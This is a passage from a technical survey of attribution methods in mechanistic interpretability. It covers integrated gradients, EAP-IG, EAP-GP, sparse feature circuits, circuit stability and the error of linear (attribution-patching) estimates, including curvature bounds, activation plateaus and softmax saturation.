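The path matters whenever inputs interact. For the AND gate $x_1x_2$, the gradient at the point $(t,t)$ on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ is $(t,t)$, so each input scores $\int_0^1t\,dt=\tfrac12$. If we raise $x_1$ before $x_2$, then $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1, because $x_2$ is still 0 while $x_1$ moves. The opposite order swaps the scores, and the total is 1 on all three paths.

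Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Other methods average over several paths. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of sharing costs, changes the inputs one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, it gives each input $\tfrac12$. Integrated gradients gives everything to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. They prove that other sets of axioms single out integrated gradients within a class of methods, which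 is a reason to choose it only if one wants those axioms for the task at hand.

The AND gate shows why one might not want completeness when approximating activation patching. Patching either input alone changes the output by 1 when starting from the clean state and by 0 when starting from the corrupted one. The two effects therefore sum to 2 or 0, while completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. So even an exact integral doesn't estimate the effect of patching each input separately, unless the inputs don't interact.

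### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can infer from attributions how a model responds to moderate changes in one input. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if $F$ is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages over orders in the same way as Shapley–Shubik.

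The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input $x_j$ can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline has some chance of lying outside that interval (for a single baseline point, it simply lies outside).
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour of interest inside the interval, it must contain every model that has this behaviour there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks qualify when the behaviour is piecewise linear.

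A user who sees only the attributions may want to distinguish two behaviours, such as an output that rises with $x_j$ and one that falls. For each behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the probability that the user recognizes it in the least favourable model. They prove that the two probabilities sum to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

Three functions of one variable show why. For each, the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and we consider changes of up to 0.5 in either direction.

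| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| $x$ up to 1.5, then $3-x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |

With one variable, completeness forces the score to equal the difference between the two endpoint values. Changing the function between the baseline and the interval around the input can therefore always produce any desired score without affecting the function's behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs. The last row is the saturated unit from above, so the same property that lets integrated gradients detect the unit's effect makes it unreliable for questions about small changes.

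The theorem rules out two common uses of these scores, unless one knows more about the model. The first is recourse, such as deciding whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some quantity to improve the model's decision, because a positive score doesn't show that increasing the input will increase the output. The second is detecting spurious features, such as checking whether a diagnosis from an X-ray depends on a watermark. Here the problem is that a model can still depend on an input whose score is zero. In one version of this second task, where the changes to the input are small enough, the plain gradient reliably separates models that respond to an input from those that barely do, while complete and linear methods can still fail.

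A worst-case theorem might not matter for ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For functions $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and for suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign in 25–50% of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. On 20 test examples, they compared attributions with the measured response to changes of up to a tenth of each feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all tests, while plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was near chance, so the image results are weak evidence about integrated gradients in particular.

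Their remedy is to query the model directly at many nearby inputs. For ten watermark pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would find more than 90% of real dependencies without false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on complicated functions and offers no alternative. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed.

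The theorem is a weaker objection to using integrated gradients inside a language model, because its first assumption places the baseline outside the range of changes the user cares about. In patching, the baseline is the activation on the other prompt, and the user wants to know how the output changes when the activation moves all the way there. If only one activation is moved, completeness guarantees that its attributions sum to exactly that change. As with the AND gate, the remaining problem is how to divide an effect among components that interact.

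### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues brought path averaging to edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, builds the path from the token embeddings of the two prompts, $e$ for the clean prompt and $e'$ for the corrupted one:

1. Save every component's clean and corrupted outputs, $z_u$ and $z_u'$, as in EAP.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, run the model on the blended embeddings $e'+\tfrac km(e-e')$, and use a backward pass to get the gradient of $M$ at the input $x_v$ of every component $v$.
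3. Average the gradients over $k$ and score each edge from $u$ to $v$ by

$$(z_u'-z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\nabla_{x_v}M\Big(e'+\tfrac km(e-e')\Big).$$

With $m=1$, the only blend is the clean prompt, and the score is the ordinary EAP score. Hanna and colleagues chose $m=5$, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, but it still scores all edges together.

Of the six tasks, EAP-IG improved on EAP most in subject-verb agreement and hypernymy, where the model must complete "diamonds, and other" with a word like "gems". On agreement, EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP had missed. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence as its metric found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit of that size was about half as faithful. The improvement was at least 0.2 on identifying a capital's country and about 0.1 for small circuits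 on Greater-Than. On the name task, EAP-IG with the logit difference as its metric did no better than EAP. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, tested with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG did better wherever the methods differed visibly.

Hanna and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching and found little evidence that EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes from greater accuracy. EAP-IG's errors were usually slightly smaller, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's scores did have a higher linear correlation with the exact scores on every task, always above 0.8, and EAP-IG was better at choosing the top edges, up to about the fiftieth. A circuit depends on a few large edges, so better scores for those can matter more than a better ranking of thousands of irrelevant ones. The hypernymy result also needs some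 caution. The EAP-IG circuit beat the circuits from exact patching scores, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that it did so by leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance but are still part of how it works.

The integral also seems to matter little. Hanna and colleagues varied $m$ from 2 to 50 on three tasks, and every value above 2 gave similar faithfulness. They suggest this may be because matched prompts are much closer together than an image and a black rectangle, or because circuit finding doesn't need an accurate integral. A simpler method averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts and uses no blends. It was worse than EAP-IG only on subject-verb agreement. If the metric followed a parabola between the prompts, these two gradients would be enough, because the average of the slopes at the two ends of a parabolic arc equals the slope of the line joining them. The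 method also avoids blended embeddings, which are unusual inputs for the model.

### Moving everything at once, or one part at a time

Because EAP-IG blends only the embeddings, completeness holds for only some of its scores. The embeddings move in a straight line and are added to every component's input, so the scores of the edges leaving them sum to the change in $M$ between the two prompts, apart from the error of using five points. The output of a later component follows a curve and may cover most of its distance in one step. A path integral would multiply each gradient by the distance covered in that step and add the results. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total distance, which can give a different result if both the gradient and the distance per step vary along the path.

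The alternative is to keep the prompt fixed and move an internal activation in a straight line. For a single component, this gives

$$\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt=M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\Delta,$$

the exact effect of patching it. But one forward pass with the replacement also gives $\Delta$, so integrating is worthwhile only if one wants to divide $\Delta$ among the entries of the activation. A compromise is to move a whole sublayer together, such as all the attention heads of one layer. Sublayers that feed into one another need separate runs, because moving the earlier one would also change the later one.

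For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, with five points per path, the costs are:

| What moves together | Paths | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, by blending embeddings | 1 | 5 forward, 5 backward |
| One sublayer (embeddings, a layer's heads or an MLP) | 25 | 125 forward, 125 backward |
| One component (embeddings, a head or an MLP) | 157 | 785 forward, 785 backward |
| One component, patched exactly | none | 157 forward |

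Zhang and Wang compare integrated gradients with second-order corrections and estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from the sublayer version were about as faithful as those from blended embeddings, so the sublayer version's extra passes made little difference on their tasks. They also tested a shortcut from the AutoCircuit software that moves every component's output towards its corrupted value in the same run. A later component's input has already shifted when it computes its output, so the procedure moves that output twice. The shortcut did worse than EAP-IG on every task except the name task.

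### Scoring sparse features

Integrating one sublayer at a time makes more sense when the sublayer contains tens of thousands of parts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a trained pair of maps that rewrites an activation $x$ as a combination of a few out of many learned directions $v_i$:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

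The coefficients $f_i$ are the latents, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon$ is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings and on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries. They treated both the latents and the error terms as components of the model, so anything the SAEs missed still received a score.

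For each sublayer, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the activations on two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". This takes up to 190 forward and backward passes for the 19 sets of latents, which is practical in such a small model. Exact patching would take a forward pass for every latent. All the latents of a sublayer move together, so their scores divide up the effect of moving the whole sublayer, and a latent's score can differ from the effect of patching it alone.

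Marks and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Attribution patching with a single gradient was already accurate for most latents and error terms. It underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, as Nanda also found for whole components in GPT-2 small. Integrated gradients was significantly more accurate in those places. Since it helped mainly there, a procedure could save computation by using it only for those components.

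On subject-verb agreement, the resulting circuits needed fewer than 100 latents and error terms to account for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because one error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues also left the first layers intact when they measured faithfulness, because latents there respond to specific words that may not appear again in the test sentences.

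They then used the scores to repair a classifier. It had learned to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it relied heavily on gender. One of the researchers looked through the latents in its circuit and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The classifier's answers matched gender 54.0% of the time, down from 87.4%. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring latents affect the output, but it doesn't test the size of the scores, since a person chose which latents to switch off.

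### EAP-GP: a path that depends on the model

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a straight path wastes many of its points. For one edge in the name task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line between the two activations. With only five points, few fall where the metric is changing.

Their method chooses the path by gradient descent. It starts at the clean activation and measures how far the model's output is from the output with the corrupted activation. It then takes a step in the direction that reduces the squared distance fastest, and repeats this five times. Let $\gamma_j$ be the activation after $j$ steps and $G$ the model's output. The rule is

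$$\gamma_{j+1}=\gamma_j-\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\|G(\gamma_j)-G(a')\|^2.$$

The edge score is again the average gradient along the path times the full difference between the two activations. The table shows results for circuits with about 800 edges, or 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small. A result of 100% equals the full model's performance.

| Method | Names: faithfulness | Names: time | Greater-Than: faithfulness | Greater-Than: time |
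|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

On the name task, this roughly matches the level Hanna and colleagues reached with exact patching scores. EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG, but extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since EAP-IG hardly improved when Hanna and colleagues used up to 50 points along its path. On Greater-Than and a test of gender stereotypes, where EAP-IG already did well, EAP-GP improved on it by only about two percentage points.

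EAP-GP's results are more convincing than its explanation in terms of saturation. A flat stretch of the path should contribute nothing to an integral, because the output doesn't change there, so including it causes no error. In the one-unit example, a path that avoided the flat half would have an average slope of 1 and give a score of 2, when the real change is 1. EAP-GP can inflate scores in the same way, because it multiplies by the full difference between the activations instead of the steps it took. Each step also has length 1 regardless of the distance to the target, so the path may not end at the corrupted activation. Completeness therefore need not hold.

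Its scores are better read as a ranking that favours edges with a steep gradient somewhere nearby. This ranking evidently helps to find faithful circuits, but it depends on details of the procedure. A method that approximated an integral should improve with more steps, yet faithfulness sometimes fell when Zhang and colleagues used more than five. They attribute the decline partly to unstable gradient directions near the corrupted input.

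### Variation between prompts

All these comparisons average scores over a dataset and report a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much such a circuit depends on the sample of prompts and on choices in the method. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG with blended embeddings, EAP-IG with blended activations, and the average of the clean and corrupted gradients.

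To measure the effect of sampling, they resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole search on each new dataset. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 800 edges each that share 600 have an index of 0.6. In other tests they paraphrased the prompts, generated new ones, corrupted the embeddings with random noise of different strengths, or replaced the mean score with the median.

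The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes. When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained many different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. Noise from the approximations caused part of the instability, but even the exact patching scores, which they computed for every edge of GPT-2 small on the name task, varied widely between prompts.

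That variation isn't necessarily a mistake. If an edge matters in one sentence and not in another, even its exact scores should differ. But when a procedure averages the scores and keeps a fixed number of edges, a small shift in the averages can move many edges across the cutoff. A larger dataset makes the averages more precise. Path averaging addresses the metric's curvature between the two prompts in a pair, so adding points to the path doesn't reduce the variation from one pair to the next. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report a circuit's stability along with the circuit.

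## How large the error of a linear estimate is

For one component and one pair of prompts, Taylor's theorem gives the exact error of the linear estimate as an integral of the metric's curvature between the two activations. Computing the leading part of that integral takes only one more backward pass, so one can estimate a score's error without patching the component.

### The second-order term and the remainder

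Let $\varphi(t)=M(a+t\delta)$ be the metric as the activation moves in a straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$. The linear estimate is the starting slope, $\varphi'(0)=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. At a later point $t$ the slope differs from it by $\int_0^t\varphi''(s)\,ds$, and adding up these differences along the path gives the error:

$$E=\Delta-\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta=\int_0^1(1-t)\,\varphi''(t)\,dt,\qquad \varphi''(t)=\delta^\top\nabla^2M(a+t\delta)\,\delta.$$

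The factor $1-t$ appears because a bend at $t$ changes the slope over the remaining $1-t$ of the path, so a bend near the start contributes more to the error than an equal bend near the end.

If the curvature kept its starting value, the integral would be $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. To bound what is left over, Zhang and Wang assume that $M$ has continuous second derivatives near the path and that some finite constant $L$ satisfies

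$$\big\|\nabla^2M(a+t\delta)-\nabla^2M(a)\big\|\le L\,t\,\|\delta\|\quad\text{for }0\le t\le1.$$

Then $\varphi''(t)$ differs from $\varphi''(0)$ by at most $L\,t\,\|\delta\|^3$, so

$$\big|E-\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta\big|\le L\|\delta\|^3\int_0^1(1-t)\,t\,dt=\frac{L\|\delta\|^3}{6}.$$

The assumption concerns only the path between the two activations, so $L$ can be different for every component and prompt.

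For example, let $M$ be the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which flattens towards 1, and take $a=1$ and $\delta=1$. The true effect is 0.150 and the linear estimate is 0.197. The second derivative at 1 is −0.091, and adding half of it to the linear estimate gives a second-order estimate of 0.151. The third derivative is at most 0.039 in size between 1 and 2, so we can use $L=0.039$, which bounds the remainder by 0.0065. The actual remainder is 0.0014, so the bound is loose even in this simple case.

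### Kinks

The derivation fails for ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly at kinks. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, point out that the Jacobian of an MLP with ReLUs depends only on which neurons are active, so it stays constant until some neuron switches on or off. The Hessian of such an MLP is zero almost everywhere, and all of the error comes from the kinks that the path crosses. If the slope of $\varphi$ jumps by $J_k$ at the point $t_k$, the same argument as before gives

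$$E=\sum_k(1-t_k)\,J_k.$$

In the earlier example of $\text{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-3)$, the unit switches off halfway between $(2,2)$ and the origin. The slope along the path jumps there from −6 to 0, which produces an error of $\tfrac12\times6=3$ over the remaining half of the path. The Hessian at the starting point is zero, so it can't be used to detect this error. In a transformer with ReLUs, the Hessian isn't zero because attention and normalization add curvature, but it still omits the jumps in slope where ReLUs switch on or off.

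The bound applies to GELU, whose third derivative never exceeds 0.78 in size, but it may not help much when the displacement is large. Suppose a neuron's input moves from −3 to 3. GELU's output rises by exactly 3, but the linear estimate of the change is −0.07, and adding the second-order term makes it −0.63. Nearly all of the function's bend lies between the two points, and the derivatives at −3 contain almost no information about it.

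### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang turn the second-order term into a diagnostic by dividing it by the linear estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}.$$

This reliability score approximates the error as a fraction of the linear estimate. By the bound above, the two differ by at most $L\|\delta\|^3/(6\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|)$. In the sigmoid example the score is 0.23 and the actual relative error is 0.24, within the guaranteed range of 0.20 to 0.26. Dividing by the true effect would be more natural, but one would have to patch the component to know it. (Measured that way, the error is 31%.)

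Other steps on the same sigmoid show when the score is informative:

| Start $a$ | Step $\delta$ | True effect | Linear estimate | Second-order estimate | Score | Actual relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.262 | 0.786 | 0.060 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.482 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.52 |
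| 6 | −6 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.059 | 3.0 | 33 |

The score is proportional to the step length and is close to the actual error for short steps. At $a=0$ the sigmoid has an inflection point, where the second derivative is zero, so the score is zero for any step length. At $a=6$, where the sigmoid is saturated, the score is well above 1. This correctly indicates that the estimate is useless, but the actual error is 11 times the score.

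Similarly, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which attribution patching ranked far too low on the name task, had a score of 1.32. That was high enough for Zhang and Wang to flag it, but its actual error was 3.4 times the estimate. The score can also be very high for a component that hardly matters, because the estimate in its denominator may be close to zero.

### Where the curvature comes from

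Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component, and not from the component's own nonlinearity. The chain rule separates the two. Let $z$ be the input to a neuron, $g(z)$ its activation, and $m$ the metric as a function of that activation. Then

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=m''(g(z))\,g'(z)^2+m'(g(z))\,g''(z).$$

The term with $m''$ is the curvature of the later layers, and the term with $g''$ is the neuron's own.

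In three models, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network, $|d^2M/dz^2|$, was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, $|g''(z)|$, and almost uncorrelated with it ($r=0.04$). Using $\tfrac12g''(z)\delta^2$ as a correction gave errors above 750%, larger than with no correction.

This comparison leaves out the factor $m'$, which converts a change in the neuron's activation into a change in the metric. Since $m'$ varies widely from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be low even if each neuron's error came entirely from its own nonlinearity. Leaving out $m'$ could also explain much of the 750%.

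Their median errors for different kinds of component are better evidence:

| What they patched | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 5.1% | 4.1% | – |
| Neuron, after its nonlinearity | – | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinearity | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Whole residual stream at a position | 42.1% | 45.4% | – |

For neuron inputs, the neuron's own nonlinearity seems to cause most of the error. The error is six to eight times as large when a neuron is patched before its GELU as when it is patched after, and the GELU is the only difference between the two cases. In a separate test on the last layer of Pythia-410M, which is followed only by a normalization and a matrix multiplication, the error for neuron inputs was still 33% with a single logit as the metric.

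Zhang and Wang's argument does hold for attention heads. They replaced each head's output just before it is multiplied by $W_O$. That multiplication is linear, so any curvature must come from later in the network. The median errors for heads are also small in newer models, at 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B.

These medians are much lower than the 15–69% errors reported earlier for the five most important components. The two sets of errors use different denominators, but the gap also suggests that typical accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the most important components.

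### Testing the bound and the score

To test the cubic bound, Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ for every attention head on 20 prompts by computing Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each path. The bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It must hold when $L$ is correct, so in the other pairs $L$ was underestimated, because three points along one direction sometimes miss the place where the curvature changes fastest. The bound was usually loose, and its median ratio to the actual remainder across all pairs was 3.4 in GPT-2 and 7.6 in Gemma.

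In GPT-2, failures were most frequent in layer 0, where the median estimate of $L$ was 0.065. The median fell steadily with depth to 0.0001 in layer 11, as expected if curvature builds up over the layers that follow. In Gemma, the median showed no such trend and stayed between 0.0001 and 0.0009 in every layer. Although $L$ was typically smaller in Gemma, the median bound was 37 times as large as in GPT-2, because the displacements were 6.6 times as long and the bound grows with the cube of their length.

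The size of the error doesn't depend only on depth. On the name task in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found the largest errors in layers 11–15 of 24, which they identify as the layers that carry out the task. The reliability scores of the most important heads were also highest in these layers.

They then tested whether the score could detect bad estimates, meaning those with a relative error above 50%, among 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had bad estimates.

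These figures imply that about 16% of the components had bad estimates, so being above the threshold roughly doubles the risk. They also imply that the flag alone, which ignores how far each score is from 0.3, has an AUC of 0.79. The full score does worse, so among components on the same side of the threshold, a higher score can't have meant a higher risk on the whole. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which components to check than for ranking them by likely error.

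Zhang and Wang got a much better result in another test. They divided components into quarters, once by the length of $\delta$ and once by the size of the true effect, and computed the AUC within each quarter. The AUC was above 0.97 in each of the upper three quarters for every model they evaluated.

Both results can be right. The bad estimates may lie mostly in the lowest quarter, where estimates and effects are so close to zero that their ratios are unstable. The pooled test also compares heads with neurons and long displacements with short ones, and a score can separate good estimates from bad ones within each group without being comparable between groups. The pooled AUC is the better guide for anyone who applies one threshold to all estimates.

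One can set aside the components with the shortest displacements before using the score, since the lengths are already known. Setting aside those with the smallest true effects would require patching. The right threshold may also vary, since the same threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components in a different test on Pythia-410M.

### Plateaus and boundaries

The score depends on derivatives at a single point, so it can miss a sharp change further along the path. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for such changes by rotating residual-stream activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat region an activation plateau.

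KL divergence makes any response look flat at first, because its slope is zero at the original activation. But rotating random vectors instead of real activations didn't produce a plateau under the same metric, so the metric doesn't fully explain the plateau for real activations.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used an ordinary distance, which doesn't have this problem. They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, blended their activations after the first layer at that position, and measured how far the final activation moved. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost in proportion to the blend. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", it hardly changed at first, jumped, and then hardly changed again. The logit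 difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed the same pattern.

A linear estimate can miss almost all of a sudden jump, such as the one in a steep sigmoid. Let $M=\sigma(20(t-\tfrac12))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from above and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The true effect of the full step is 1.00. The linear estimate at the start is 0.0009, and the second-order term raises it to 0.010. The reliability score is 10, so it would correctly flag the estimate as unreliable, but derivatives at the start can't recover the size of the jump. At the midpoint the slope is 5, five times the average over the whole step.

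Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models responded almost linearly. They saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

A path typically crossed only one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's gated MLP changed sign. The number of units that switch is therefore a poor measure of the error. In the formula for kinks, jumps in slope with opposite signs cancel, so the error is large only when many of them have the same sign.

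Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLPs. When they replaced each MLP's output with its average over the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, whereas doing the same to the attention outputs changed little. A version of the model without layer normalization had almost the same plateaus. The plateaus became flatter, and the boundaries sharper, with every additional layer between the change and the measurement. However, the experiment changed only the last position, so it couldn't reveal effects that depend on changes to the keys and values at earlier positions.

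How far an activation can move before it leaves a plateau depends on the direction. *Finding features in transformers* reports that three models responded to much smaller rotations in contrastive directions than in random ones. A contrastive direction is the difference between average activations on two matched sets of prompts, such as English and Mandarin sentences. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. This is a problem for linear estimates because the displacement between two matched prompts resembles a contrastive direction more than a random one.

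They also rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. If the later layers responded linearly, the rotations that just reach a fixed response would form an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 in their formula. Random directions gave an exponent of 2.03 on average and contrastive ones 2.42. The departure from linearity is consistent across six model families but small. With an exponent of 2.42, activations have to rotate only about 6% further towards an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions than towards either direction alone to reach the same response.

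In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) link plateaus directly to the Jacobian. They moved activations around circles in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. This speed is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of travel. It was low around each activation from real text and peaked between two of them, forming a barrier that was absent between synthetic activations with similar statistics. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.94 or more in every model. A gradient taken at either of two real activations will therefore tend to miss the fastest changes in output between them.

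These findings are consistent with evidence that small changes have linear effects. *Chaos in reason* (2026) moved a token's activation by different small distances and found that the effect in later layers grew as the distance to the power $0.993\pm0.007$, where a linear response would give 1. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) also found a linear response to small interventions in GPT-2-style models, but only within a limited range. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that the Jacobians of a layer in Gemma-2-2B align across related prompts.

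*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) concludes that small linear models describe local behaviour better as language models grow. The boundaries between regions can still get sharper, since a function can become closer to linear within each region while changing more abruptly from one region to the next.

In practice, the error depends on whether a patch stays within one region. If a head's displacement is perpendicular to the residual stream and a tenth as long, adding it rotates the stream by about 6 degrees. This is far less than the 40 degrees at which GPT-2 small began to respond to random rotations, although the boundary may be much closer in a sensitive direction. Replacing the whole stream can rotate it much further.

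### When the error is small

The error tends to be small when few nonlinear operations lie between the patched activation and the metric. The estimates of $L$ in GPT-2 and the sharpening of plateaus from layer to layer are both consistent with this. A component's own nonlinearity counts as one of these operations, so a linear estimate tends to be more accurate when a neuron is patched after its GELU than before it.

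Low curvature of the metric along $\delta$ also reduces the error, even if the Hessian has large entries elsewhere. For the AND gate $a_1a_2$, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are 1, but changing $a_1$ alone gives $\delta^\top H\delta=0$, so the linear estimate is exact. Changing both inputs from 0 to 1 has a true effect of 1, but the linear estimate is 0. Similarly, an attention head's output is linear in its value vectors while the attention weights stay fixed, but not when both change.

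Finally, linear estimates are more accurate when the displacement is short. Zhang and Wang also patched single latents of sparse autoencoders in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, about 2,500 in each of two layers. The linear estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, whereas estimates for patching the whole stream in the same model had a median error of 42%.

The error also depends on the replacement activation. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% when the replacement came from a prompt with one random token changed, 16% when it came from a different prompt, and 18% when it was zero. The order was different in Pythia-1B, where the random tokens produced unusually long displacements and the median error was 43%, compared with 13–14% for the other two replacements.

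## Why attention can hide an effect from the gradient

A linear estimate on the flat part of a sigmoid can be more than 30 times too small, as in the earlier example where the input fell from 6 to 0. Attention has the same problem, because the softmax weight on a position is a sigmoid of that position's score when the other scores stay fixed. When a head attends almost entirely to one token, that token's weight is on the flat part of the sigmoid.

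### The derivative of a softmax

Take one query position, with attention scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and weights $A_1,\dots,A_n$. The logarithm of a weight is $\ln A_k=s_k-\ln\sum_m e^{s_m}$. If we differentiate with respect to $s_j$, the left side gives $\frac{1}{A_k}\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j}$. The right side gives $1-A_j$ if $k=j$ and $-A_j$ otherwise. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j}=A_j(1-A_j),\qquad \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j}=-A_jA_k\quad(k\ne j).$$

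As a matrix, the Jacobian of the softmax is $\text{diag}(A)-AA^\top$. The head averages the values $v_k$ with these weights, so its output, before the multiplication by $W_O$, is $o=\sum_kA_kv_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j}=A_jv_j-A_j\sum_kA_kv_k=A_j(v_j-o).$$

A score therefore has a small gradient if its weight is close to zero, or if its value $v_j$ is close to the head's output. The output can be close to $v_j$ because position $j$ has nearly all the weight, which is called saturation. It can also be close because the other attended positions have the same value, which leads to a different problem called self-repair.

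### A saturated head

Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores 6 and 0 and values 1 and 0. The first weight and the output are both 0.9975. The slope of the output with respect to the first score is $0.9975\times(1-0.9975)=0.0025$, so the linear estimate for lowering that score to 0 is $-6\times0.0025=-0.015$. The actual change is −0.50, because the two weights become equal and the output falls to 0.5, so the estimate is only 3% of the true effect.

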